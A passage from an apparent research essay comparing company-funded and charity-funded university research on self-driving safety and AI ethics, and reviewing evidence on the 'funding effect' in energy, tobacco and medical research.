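None of the titles mentions a safety case for a whole car, safety drivers, ethics, the rules for road testing, snow or roadworks. Several papers deal with recognising rare objects, which could help in snow and around roadworks. One planning paper proposes a merging controller with a probabilistic assurance of safety. That paper and the validation paper are probably the closest the centre came to safety assurance, but each deals with only one component or one manoeuvre.

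Argo mostly got the research it had announced, on perception and decision-making. The CMU Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research (2019), as the centre later called itself, also lists "simulation, validation and verification" under one of its three research themes, yet only one paper in 46 has validation as its main subject. Titles are a rough guide to what papers cover, and the university doesn't explain how it chose the papers for the list. Some may have had other funding, and the list may omit some of the centre's work. Argo also closed less than three and a half years into the planned five, and more work on validation might have followed if it had stayed open.

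The list also suggests why perception dominated. Argo was already working with Ramanan and another Carnegie Mellon researcher, Simon Lucey, in November 2017, according to FenderBender's *Argo AI Partners with Universities for Self-Driving Cars Research* (2017). Their task was to help cars interpret the three-dimensional world and identify people on the road. Ramanan or Lucey is an author of 39 of the 46 papers. John Dolan of the university's Robotics Institute is an author of four of the five on planning and control. A company that builds a centre around computer vision researchers will get computer vision papers without asking for them. This looks like industrial selection, though Ramanan's two jobs make it hard to separate the company's choice of topics from his.

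### Toyota's broader agenda at MIT

Toyota announced in September 2015 that it would spend about $50 million over five years on centres at MIT and Stanford, with $25 million going to each university. It hired Gill Pratt, a former manager at the Pentagon's research agency, to direct the joint effort, while a professor led each centre (Toyota, 2015). Stanford's SAIL-Toyota Center planned to study perception, learning, reasoning and interaction, including how a driver and a computer could comfortably share control (Stanford News, *Stanford, Toyota to collaborate on AI research effort*).

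The MIT centre, based in the university's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, published 25 project descriptions in Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center's *Projects*. Many cover perception and planning, as at Carnegie Mellon, and six are about robots that walk, grasp or do housework. But the list also includes several projects on parts of the safety problem that are missing from Argo's list:

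- a project on formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, motivated by the point that even a small chance of an accident per mile could be catastrophic across a huge fleet
- a safety interlock that would switch the car to a cautious mode when it detected that a more complicated component was beginning to fail
- about four projects on drivers' attention, stress and ability to manage risk, one of which covers the handover of control from car to driver
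- a project on control systems that could explain their actions to police, insurers and injured people after a crash

The interlock project led to further work with Toyota staff. *Certified Control for Self‑Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2019) had eight authors, two of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute. It describes a separate, trusted component that can prevent safety violations even if the main controller fails. According to MIT CSAIL, Toyota paid part of the cost, and the project led to a patent filing. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to fund assurance, at least when the result is a device it might put in a car.

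Toyota's plans for its products also help to explain the work on drivers. Pratt said in 2015 that Toyota would always assume a person was at the wheel, CIO reported in *Toyota funds AI research to build autonomous cars*. CSAIL's first idea was a car whose driver pays attention throughout while an automated system stands ready to prevent a crash, according to MIT News' *CSAIL joins with Toyota on $25 million research center for autonomous cars*. An inattentive driver was a problem with the product Toyota meant to sell, and would remain one after testing ended. A company trying to remove the driver has an overlapping problem, but only during testing, when an employee sits at the wheel.

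### Intel's institute and its interest in standards

Intel launched a research centre for "Safe Automated Vehicles" in Karlsruhe, Germany, in October 2019, with academic partners including the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Fraunhofer. Intel said that institutions submit proposals to its university centres, and a committee of technical leaders from its laboratories and business groups selects the best. Large institutions could get between $500,000 and $1.5 million a year, though this range is for Intel's university grants in general, not for Karlsruhe specifically. The company encouraged publication and hoped to use the results in its products. Intel's account is much more explicit about the sponsor's role in choosing projects than the announcements from Carnegie Mellon or MIT, but without a list of the chosen projects, we can't tell whether Intel favoured performance over assurance.

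Intel also supported research on rules in Arizona, where in 2018 it became a founding partner of the state's Institute for Automated Mobility, alongside public agencies and three universities. The institute was to study the liability, regulatory and safety implications of automated vehicles and develop standards for the industry, according to Stone (2018), in *Intel becomes first partner for Arizona’s new Institute for Automated Driving*. Intel's Mobileye division had introduced its own formal model of safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 2017, and an Intel executive named it as an example of the standards and policies the institute might work on. Research on standards could greatly benefit a company that already has one to offer, and could also help everyone else if the standard is good.

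### A charity's programme at York

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme was founded to work on assurance. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering research and safety, pledged £10 million, and the university added £2 million. The programme began in January 2018 with five years of funding (University of York, 2017) and ended in 2023. It covered robots and autonomous systems in general, so only 4 of the 26 demonstration projects in University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* concern cars, while 11 concern health and social care.

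Three of the car projects closely match the gaps in Argo's list. One developed an approach to assurance for road vehicles based on claims, arguments and evidence, and contributed to work on national and international standards. The University of York announced the other two among five grants on 1 July 2019, a week after the Carnegie Mellon centre was announced (*£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics*, 2019). In one, the Australian National University would develop tests for an automatic safety rating, similar to the star ratings for new cars. In the other, the universities of Virginia and York would work with Carnegie Mellon on how a car can safely hand control back to a safety driver. That team later tested its system in a driving simulator in Virginia. The fourth car project, at Oxford, studied how vehicles could explain their decisions.

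The table compares the three research lists, counting papers for Argo and projects for the others. A project description may propose more work than the resulting papers report.

| Part of the safety problem | Argo centre, 46 papers | Toyota centre at MIT, 25 projects | York programme, 4 car projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 38, including mapping and general methods | Many | Part of the Oxford project |
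| Prediction and planning | 7 | Several | None as the main topic |
| Assurance of the whole car | None; 1 on validating a classifier | Formal verification and a safety interlock | Safety rating; claims, arguments and evidence |
| Safety drivers | None | None, but several on ordinary drivers | Handing back control |
| Rules for road testing | None | None; 1 on accountability after crashes | None specifically; some work on standards |

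York's 26 demonstration projects involved more than £5.5 million of investment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation, or a little over £200,000 each. At that average, the four car projects would have cost less than £1 million, compared with the $15 million that Argo promised. This estimate understates York's work on cars, because its core research on assurance also applied to them.

### Payer, skills or purpose

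Toyota paid for formal verification at its MIT centre, which counts against the simple rule, suggested by comparing only Argo and York, that companies fund work on performance and leave proof to charities. The charity also has some ties to industry. Part of its money comes from the profits of Lloyd's Register Group, an engineering and technical services business that could benefit if customers wanted more help with safety assurance.

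Each department's skills explain much of what companies paid it to study. York had 30 years of experience in safety engineering, and John McDermid, a specialist in the subject, led its programme. Argo chose experts in computer vision. But skills can't be the whole explanation, since Carnegie Mellon also had people able to work on safety drivers, as the York grant shows. Argo could have looked beyond the researchers it already knew.

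MIT provides a closer comparison, because Toyota funded both CSAIL and another laboratory there, the AgeLab. Through a separate programme, its Collaborative Safety Research Center, Toyota worked with the AgeLab to study what else drivers do while driving on highways, with and without driver assistance. Toyota (2025) counted this as the programme's 100th completed project. The AgeLab specialised in driver behaviour, and its study differed in kind from CSAIL's work on perception. But Automotive Fleet reported that the AgeLab had taken on perception and motion planning in an earlier phase of Toyota's funding. The laboratory may have wanted to expand in that direction anyway, but the change shows that a department's existing skills don't determine what it studies.

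The centres' stated purposes fit the results best. Argo's centre mostly studied perception and York's studied assurance, as each had set out to do. But the funder helps to write the purpose, which limits how much it explains. Lloyd's Register Foundation published a review in 2016 that identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to using autonomous systems, and then funded York, a university known for that subject. By the tests used for companies, this was both direct choice and selection. The charity steered research too, but towards assurance, which Argo's centre had largely not studied.

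Companies also have an innocent reason to leave assurance to others. A method for showing that cars are safe is most useful when regulators and competitors all accept it, so one company has little reason to pay the whole cost. Argo's published perception research also helped competitors, but Argo could hope to hire the students who had done the work. Car makers do join assurance research when the cost is shared. In Germany, manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes spent about three years developing a safety argument for AI in cars with government funding, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. In the United States, the Department of Transportation and the National Science Foundation helped pay for *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which proposes a driver licensing test and a driving intelligence test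 for self-driving cars. They also supported the follow-up results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026).

This doesn't show what the Carnegie Mellon researchers would have studied without Argo's funding. They might have written much the same papers with government money, or fewer of them. Argo may also have done its assurance work internally, where engineers could examine the whole car and its software. If so, the absence of that work from the university's list would not mean the company neglected it. The absence would still matter to outsiders, who could read about Argo's detectors but not about its case for putting the cars on the road.

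Comparing Ramanan's and Lucey's papers from before 2017 with their later ones would show whether the two researchers changed topic after Argo arrived. General Motors also had a self-driving laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, under Raj Rajkumar. Comparing its publications with the Argo-funded work would show how much the research agenda varied between two companies paying for research at the same university.

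## Which AI safety problems company money reaches

For self-driving cars, an outsider can compare a sponsor's announcement with the list of papers from the centre it funds. Company money for research on the safety and ethics of AI in general is harder to follow, because much of it goes to individual professors as grants and awards. Researchers have counted company-funded professors, company-funded papers, and safety papers by company staff, but none of these counts shows which safety problems companies paid universities to study.

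### Facebook's institute in Munich

It isn't clear how many university centres on AI safety or ethics depend on a single AI company. One well-documented example is the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which opened in 2019 with money from Facebook (now Meta). Stanford's Center for AI Safety, by contrast, listed no frontier lab among its funders in February 2026, and Argo and Toyota paid for work on cars and robots.

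Facebook promised the new TUM institute an initial $7.5 million over five years (Quiñonero Candela, 2019, *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*). That is $1.5 million a year, enough for seven researchers at a full cost of $200,000 each. The director was Christoph Lütge, who had held a chair in business ethics at TUM since 2010. An advisory board from universities, civil society and industry would help identify research questions, and the institute would look for other funders.

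Facebook had little formal say in the research. Its spokesperson said the researchers would not have to report to the company on what they chose to study or publish (Williams, 2019, *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new*). TUM said Facebook would not sit on any advisory board. But Facebook's announcement also offered "an industry perspective on academic research proposals" to make them "more actionable and impactful". TUM said the researchers could ignore this advice, though it would come from the only funder the announcement named.

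TUM called the money a "financial gift". In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government for the wording of the contract. The science ministry replied that it did not have the exact text, but it ruled out any influence by Facebook because the university had said the support came without conditions (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). Christian Kreiss, a professor at Hochschule Aalen and a critic of the deal, later wrote that TUM needed Facebook's prior written approval to appoint a different director. If so, the company could veto the institute's most important appointment, though not any particular project.

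Some of the planned topics touched on Facebook's business. Research Professional News listed health, policymaking, business and the web economy. Lütge also wanted to study trust and fairness when people "receive certain information by way of algorithms", a fair description of Facebook's news feed. AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) reported that when the institute opened in October, its first projects ranged from AI in autonomous vehicles to regulation. Research on the ethics of self-driving cars posed little threat to a social media company, but without a full list of projects, that isn't enough to show that the funding distracted researchers from problems closer to Facebook's business.

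Facebook seems to have chosen Munich because TUM already wanted to do this work. TUM had studied technology and society at a dedicated centre since 2012, and it put the new institute inside that centre. Facebook's money paid to expand the work.

Facebook could also benefit whatever the institute studied, because a company with a controversial reputation gains something just from announcing that it funds ethics research. Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* described Facebook as arguably the most controversial user of AI in the world. Köver (2019), in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* ("Why Facebook is funding an ethics institute in Munich"), called the funding a successful piece of marketing, while Lütge called it a "win-win situation".

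### Grants to professors and shared institutes

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to find out how many of the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had taken money from large technology companies. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found company money for 77 professors and none for 72. The other 118 had not published enough about their funding to tell.

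Abdalla and Abdalla report that 52% of the professors with known funding had received company money. Another 118 professors had unknown funding, so the share across all 267 could be as low as 29%, if none of the 118 had company money, or as high as 73%, if all of them did. Professors who list their funding in detail may also have the most funding to list.

Among professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, 19 had received company money, 14 had not, and the funding of 16 was unknown. Of those whose funding was known, 58% had received company money, the same share as among professors working on AI of any kind (48 of 83). So there is no sign that companies sought out professors who wrote about ethics. They seem to have funded AI researchers generally, some of whom also wrote about ethics.

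The share rises to 97%, or 32 of 33, when Abdalla and Abdalla add doctoral funding and any past work for the companies, including internships and consulting. This broader measure counts an old summer internship the same as a large current grant. Neither measure includes how much money a professor received or what it was for. The four universities are also among the richest in the field, and the count predates ChatGPT.

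Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors will adapt their work to please companies that might fund it. Their count shows how many had an opportunity to do so, but it doesn't compare the research topics of funded and unfunded professors, or of the same professors before and after an award.

Companies also share the cost of research with governments. The Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto, got about a third of its funding from industry and most of the rest from governments. If all the companies left, its other funders would have to give 50% more to maintain its budget. Abdalla and Abdalla say the institute stayed largely quiet about ethical problems its funders caused, but they accept that the funding may not be the reason. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly sponsored a $20 million programme on "fairness in AI". In a programme like this, the sponsors set the topic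 and researchers propose the projects.

### Anthropic's economic research fund

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic pledged an initial $200 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, about 27 times what Facebook had promised Munich. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Economic Futures Research Fund will pay for research trials and for evaluations of public policies that Anthropic considers promising. The company gave few details that day, so it was unclear how much would go to universities or who would choose the grants.

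Anthropic directly and publicly chose the economic effects of AI as a topic deserving $200 million before any researcher had applied. If the company also decides which policies are promising enough to test, it will narrow the agenda again.

Anthropic announced the fund alongside its own policy proposals. The same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay recommending better data on job losses, incentives to keep people in work and, if the losses prove more permanent, measures such as a universal basic income. The company therefore already favours some of the policies the fund might evaluate, much as Intel had its own safe-driving standard when it supported research on standards. A well-run trial could still show that a policy Anthropic favours doesn't work.

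Unlike the tobacco industry's grants for cell biology, the fund addresses a harm that Anthropic expects products like its own to cause. But research on how governments can cushion job losses largely takes those products as given. The fund may or may not cover the separate question of whether companies should release such systems more slowly, or design them to assist workers instead of replacing them. Labour economists might reasonably reply that they need the money either way, because few other funders could pay for policy trials on this scale.

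### What company and university researchers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the published work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

The researchers searched titles and abstracts in a large open database for terms such as "language model" or "GPT". They added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, which the database covered poorly. This gave them 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They then used a keyword search and an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies, and used the model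 to sort these into eight categories.

Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

On this basis, safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, and mostly examined models before release. The universities did much more work on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

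Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for eight subjects they considered high-risk once a system is in use. They found matches in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). These are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. The table gives rates rather than counts because the universities published more than twice as many papers.

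| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University rate per 1,000 | Company rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
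| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The companies published about twice as often as the universities on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other errors. Errors annoy paying customers, so a company has an obvious reason to study them. Without that subject, the overall gap would widen to about 3% for the companies against 5% for the universities. The universities published almost three times as often as the companies on misinformation, which often harms people who aren't the company's customers. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion, disclosure and copyright, although the numbers are too small to draw firm conclusions.

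The 4% and 6% depend heavily on the choice of search terms. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. It would also catch papers that had little to do with safety, and the classification counted only 26% of the medical papers as safety research. None of the eight subjects covers biological weapons or a model escaping its developers' control, which many safety researchers would rank among the most serious risks. The dataset also appears to omit an OpenAI paper on alignment that had about 13,000 citations.

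Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by where the authors worked, not by who paid for the research, which is the biggest limitation for a study of sponsorship. If Google paid for a Stanford professor's project, the paper would count as academic. Three of the six universities are also in Abdalla and Abdalla's survey, where many professors had received company money. If that money shifts university research towards the companies' interests, comparing universities with companies will understate its effect, because the university figures already include some of that influence.

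Strauss and colleagues measured what people published. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cite their count when they write that attention to problems such as bias in deployed models is "less likely to be supported", which could be read as a finding about grants. The data also stop in March 2025, so they can't show whether companies have published more about systems in use since then.

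### Company-funded papers and their citations

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They used a database of funders' names extracted from the papers' acknowledgements, checked the more common names by hand, and used software to match the rest to known companies. Their main results cover 2018 to 2022.

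Companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies 51%. The rest acknowledged no funding. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Research on language made up 31% of the company-funded papers, and computer vision 27%. Each field accounts for a little over a quarter of all papers at the ten conferences, so at this coarse level the companies did not strongly favour either. The study does not separate safety papers from other papers.

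Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but these percentages are less reliable. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, and it normally grows more slowly than the number of papers. Dividing by the number of papers therefore favours the smallest group, which was the company-funded papers.

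The difference in medians doesn't show that company money made the papers more influential. Companies may pick researchers who would have been widely cited anyway, and they pay for software and datasets that other people cite whenever they use them. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of only 0.133 between the type of funding and citations. They say this explains 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

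The study's title also mentions "greater insularity" and "larger recency bias". Company-funded papers gave about two percentage points more of their citations to other company-funded papers than the average across papers with company funding, other funding and no funding. But the other two groups cited their own group even more disproportionately, so this is weak evidence that company-funded research is insular. The works cited by company-funded papers were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and about 5 for those with none, a difference of only three or four months at most.

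The range of subjects that the papers cited is a better clue about research agendas. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations from company-funded papers, 75% from papers with other funding and 72% from unfunded ones. Company-funded papers thus cited a slightly narrower range of fields, though the study can't show whether the funding caused this.

Acknowledgements miss some funding because authors forget it or leave it out. They may also omit company salaries, so a paper by a company's own staff could count as unfunded. Strauss and colleagues recorded topics and employers, while Gnewuch and Ruas recorded funders and citations. To find out which safety problems company money reaches, someone would need to record both topic and funder for the same safety papers.

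### Why systems in use get so little study

Sponsors' preferences might explain the small number of papers on deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to investigate or publicise findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. The companies' greater interest in errors than in misinformation fits this view, but it is more direct evidence about their own staff than about the professors they fund.

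*A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 academics in university AI networks in the United States, Britain and Australia, held between May 2022 and March 2023. Some said they had adjusted their research agendas to match what industry wanted. Others described their work in terms that appealed to companies, which may change a grant application more than the research. One humanities scholar had made a pragmatic choice to "shape a research agenda that could get funded".

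Berman and colleagues found that pressure also came from public funders and universities, which rewarded academics for working with industry, sometimes by tying promotion or a network's funding to it. A professor might therefore move towards a company's interests to please a dean or a government agency. The interviews show that this happens, but the published summary gives no figure for how often.

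Researchers may also have chosen their topics because they thought those topics were the most important. Someone who believes that an advanced model could escape human control has good reason to study it before release, because afterwards might be too late. Strauss and colleagues partly accept this explanation, saying that concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or future) shaped company research and then spread to universities through centres such as Stanford HAI. They think this distracts from present harms, but a researcher who shares the concern would consider it a sensible priority. Three charitable funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Omidyar Network, supported their study, and its choice of eight high-risk subjects also reflects a judgement about importance.

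The universities' low figure somewhat supports this explanation. If company preference were the main reason for the shortage, university researchers would probably have studied the eight subjects far more than company staff did. They studied them only somewhat more, at 6% against 4%. However, company money may also have influenced the universities, and these figures don't measure how much.

Lack of data could also explain much of the universities' figure. Companies can see how millions of people use their models, what goes wrong and how the models respond. Outside researchers mostly rely on press reports of incidents, a few collections of chat logs, and their own tests of public systems. A professor studying whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers more dependent on it would learn little from testing the model in a laboratory.

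This can't explain why company researchers, who have the data, publish so little on the same subjects. They may be doing the research and keeping it private, in which case a count of papers wouldn't include it. Some differences between the two groups may have simpler causes. Several of the six universities have medical schools with hospitals nearby, which would help explain why the universities published on medical settings at more than twice the companies' rate.

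### How to separate the explanations

A randomised trial could test the three explanations for university research. Suppose 180 academics who work on AI safety each receive $100,000 to study whatever they like. A company pays for half of the grants and a public agency pays for the other half, assigned at random. A second random draw gives half of the academics optional access to detailed, anonymised records from a deployed AI system. Reviewers who don't know who was in which group then record what each academic studied.

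| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| People with access to the records study deployed systems more often, whoever paid | Lack of data |
| People with company money study deployed systems less often, although nobody told them to | Sponsors' preferences |
| Few people in any group study deployed systems | Researchers' own judgement |

More than one explanation could be right. A trial of this size would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference, by the usual statistical standard, if 20% of academics with the records studied deployed systems and 6% of those without them did. The grants would cost $18 million, or 9% of Anthropic's economic research fund. Offering the records might itself suggest a topic, so the organisers should offer the other academics an equally attractive dataset on a different topic.

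The trial would leave out industrial selection, because it would assign grants at random, whereas a real sponsor chooses its recipients. To study selection, an investigator would need a company's past grant applications, including the ones it rejected. If successful applicants had already worked on different problems from unsuccessful ones, the company was selecting. If applicants who narrowly won or lost had similar records beforehand but worked on different problems afterwards, the money probably changed what the winners studied. University researchers could assemble the publication records themselves, but they would need the company's help to identify rejected applicants.

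## Whether sponsored centres report friendlier findings

A company may get friendlier findings from a centre it funds even if it lets the centre choose its own topics. Sheldon Krimsky called the tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor the "funding effect", according to Food Politics' *Meat industry* (2026). This differs from agenda-setting, because a centre can study the most important question and still favour its sponsor in the answer, or can honestly answer a question its sponsor chose.

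Suppose a chatbot company funds a university centre. A fair reading of the evidence would show that heavy use makes some lonely teenagers more dependent on the chatbot, and that students who use it get slightly better at algebra. The company would prefer the centre to study the effect on algebra rather than the effect on dependence.

| Question | Honest answer | Leaning answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does heavy use make lonely teenagers more dependent? | Yes, for some of them | "No clear effect", after a study lasting two weeks |
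| Does the chatbot help students with algebra? | Slightly | "A large gain", compared with students who had no help at all |

Reviewers could find nothing wrong with the honest algebra study, but it would not examine the teenagers. The two-week study would count as a success in a tally of research topics, because the centre took on the harder question.

### University energy centres and natural gas

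Most research on the funding effect compares individual studies. Almond, Du and Papp (2022) looked for the effect in whole centres in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, so their study is the closest test of the kind of sponsorship discussed here. They chose natural gas because all the major fossil fuel companies produce it and its role in climate policy is contested. Burning gas causes less local pollution than burning coal, but gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

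Researchers collected 1,706 reports published between 2009 and 2020 by 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*. The reports contained more than a million sentences. Most such reports do not go through a journal's peer review. The researchers then looked up each centre's main donors in public sources. Three centres stood out for their fossil fuel money: Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, the MIT Energy Initiative and Stanford's Precourt Institute for Energy. The other 23 did not prominently list such funders.

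The researchers measured favourability with VADER, a program that looks up the emotional charge of words and gives each sentence a score from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). They compared the scores of sentences mentioning gas with those of sentences mentioning solar, wind or hydro power.

The three funded centres wrote more positively about gas than about renewable energy. The other centres were roughly neutral about gas and more positive about solar and hydro power. The funded centres' tone was "indistinguishable" from that of two American trade groups that exist to promote gas. The three centres also wrote more warmly, in both reports and tweets, when they mentioned companies that funded them.

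Jason Bordoff, who directs the Columbia centre, and Geoffrey Heal, another Columbia professor, published a detailed rebuttal. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, point out that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence, whatever the sentence says about gas. It gave "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" a score of 0.735. They also checked the 1,556 passages on gas from Columbia's reports and found that about a third were not proper sentences. Some were tables, page headers or scraps of footnotes, and VADER rated almost 80% of these as positive. When they asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in each of the 1,556 passages, the result changed a great deal:

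| Attitude to gas in Columbia's passages | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This shows that VADER is a poor guide to what any one report says about gas, but not that the difference between centres is false. Removing the broken passages would lower Columbia's positive share only from 68% to about 62%. VADER also gave a positive score to the neutral statement that roughly half of buildings use gas for heating, probably because it counts "natural" as a positive word. That would raise gas scores at every centre, so it could distort a comparison of gas with wind but couldn't explain why three centres scored higher on gas than the other 23. Bordoff and Heal put only Columbia's passages through ChatGPT, so someone would have to rescore the other centres too to find out whether the gap remains under a better measure.

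Their objection to the comparison group is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about geopolitics, markets and economic development, while many of the other centres focus on climate change and sustainability. A report on Russian pipelines will discuss gas differently from a report on methane leaks, whoever funds them. Harvard's Belfer Center, which works on similar topics to the Columbia centre, was not in the comparison group.

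Some of the study's other results also fit the funding explanation badly. *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), which Bordoff and Heal sent to the journal, notes that centres with less fossil-fuel funding were more favourable towards oil than those with more, although most sponsors earn far more from oil than from gas. The less-funded centres were also more positive about gas than about wind.

The million sentences make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the study covered only three funded centres. Anything else those three have in common, such as size, prestige or an interest in energy markets, could produce the same pattern. But if some of the 23 centres received fossil fuel money without disclosing it, the study would have understated any real difference.

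A committee at Columbia considered both the study and the rebuttal. It took no side on the method, but said the study illustrated the risk of bias, and of the appearance of bias, that comes with significant fossil fuel funding (Columbia University, 2026). According to its report, fossil fuel companies provided roughly 15% of the centre's funding in the 2025 financial year. The other funders could replace that money by giving about 18% more. The share may have been different when the centre wrote the reports that the study examined. But if the funding did affect the centre's tone, it may have done so without making up most of the budget.

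### How large the effect is elsewhere

Researchers have measured the funding effect more directly in tobacco and medicine, where they can compare many studies of the same question. Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that in 1978 a polling firm advised the American tobacco industry to develop and publicise "credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful". *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles. Authors with tobacco industry affiliations had written 29 of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was not harmful.

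Barnes and Bero then controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review. Only industry affiliation predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Odds ratios can make a difference in probability look much larger than it is. The published figures imply that about 31 of the articles had industry-affiliated authors and that about 29 of these (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Affiliated authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm.

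The effect for drugs and medical devices is much smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on a treatment's effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Only four papers covered reports of harm, too few to settle whether sponsorship affected those reports.

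Exaggerated versions of both findings have since circulated. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) quotes Lisa Bero, an author of both studies, as saying that tobacco-sponsored reviews were "almost 90 times more likely" to find no harm, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. It also states that sponsored drug studies were about 30 times more likely to report that a drug worked, when the correct figure is about 27% more likely.

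A reader using a standard checklist would rate the sponsored studies in Cochrane's review at least as highly as the others and miss their bias towards the sponsor. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients, concealed which treatment came next, followed patients up and reported all their outcomes. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did.

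Sponsored studies often report neutral findings rather than favourable ones. A finding of "no clear evidence of harm" may be enough for a company whose product may be dangerous. Food Politics' *Industry funding analysis of the week* (2025) describes an analysis of 44 studies of meat and heart risk. Of the 15 independent studies, 11 reported unfavourable results for meat and 4 reported neutral ones. Of the 29 with meat industry links, 23 reported neutral results, 6 favourable and none unfavourable.

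### How a study leans without fraud

Researchers make many defensible choices when they design a study, and a sponsor can benefit if enough of those choices lean in its favour. Sponsors often help make them. When Bero and her colleagues questioned lead academic investigators of company-funded drug trials, 92% said the sponsor had been involved in the design.

From 1996 the tobacco industry cited the 16 Cities Study as evidence that people breathed less second-hand smoke at work than at home, and that workplace restrictions were therefore unnecessary. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, traced the study's origins through internal industry documents. In a later letter, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007), they explained that the tobacco company RJ Reynolds had originated the study, and that it combined workplaces that restricted smoking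 with workplaces that did not. In an invented example, average exposure is 1 unit in workplaces with restrictions, 9 in those without, and 6 in homes with a smoker. If there are equally many workplaces of each kind, the workplace average is 5, so work looks safer than home, although people in the workplaces without restrictions breathe 50% more smoke than people in the homes.

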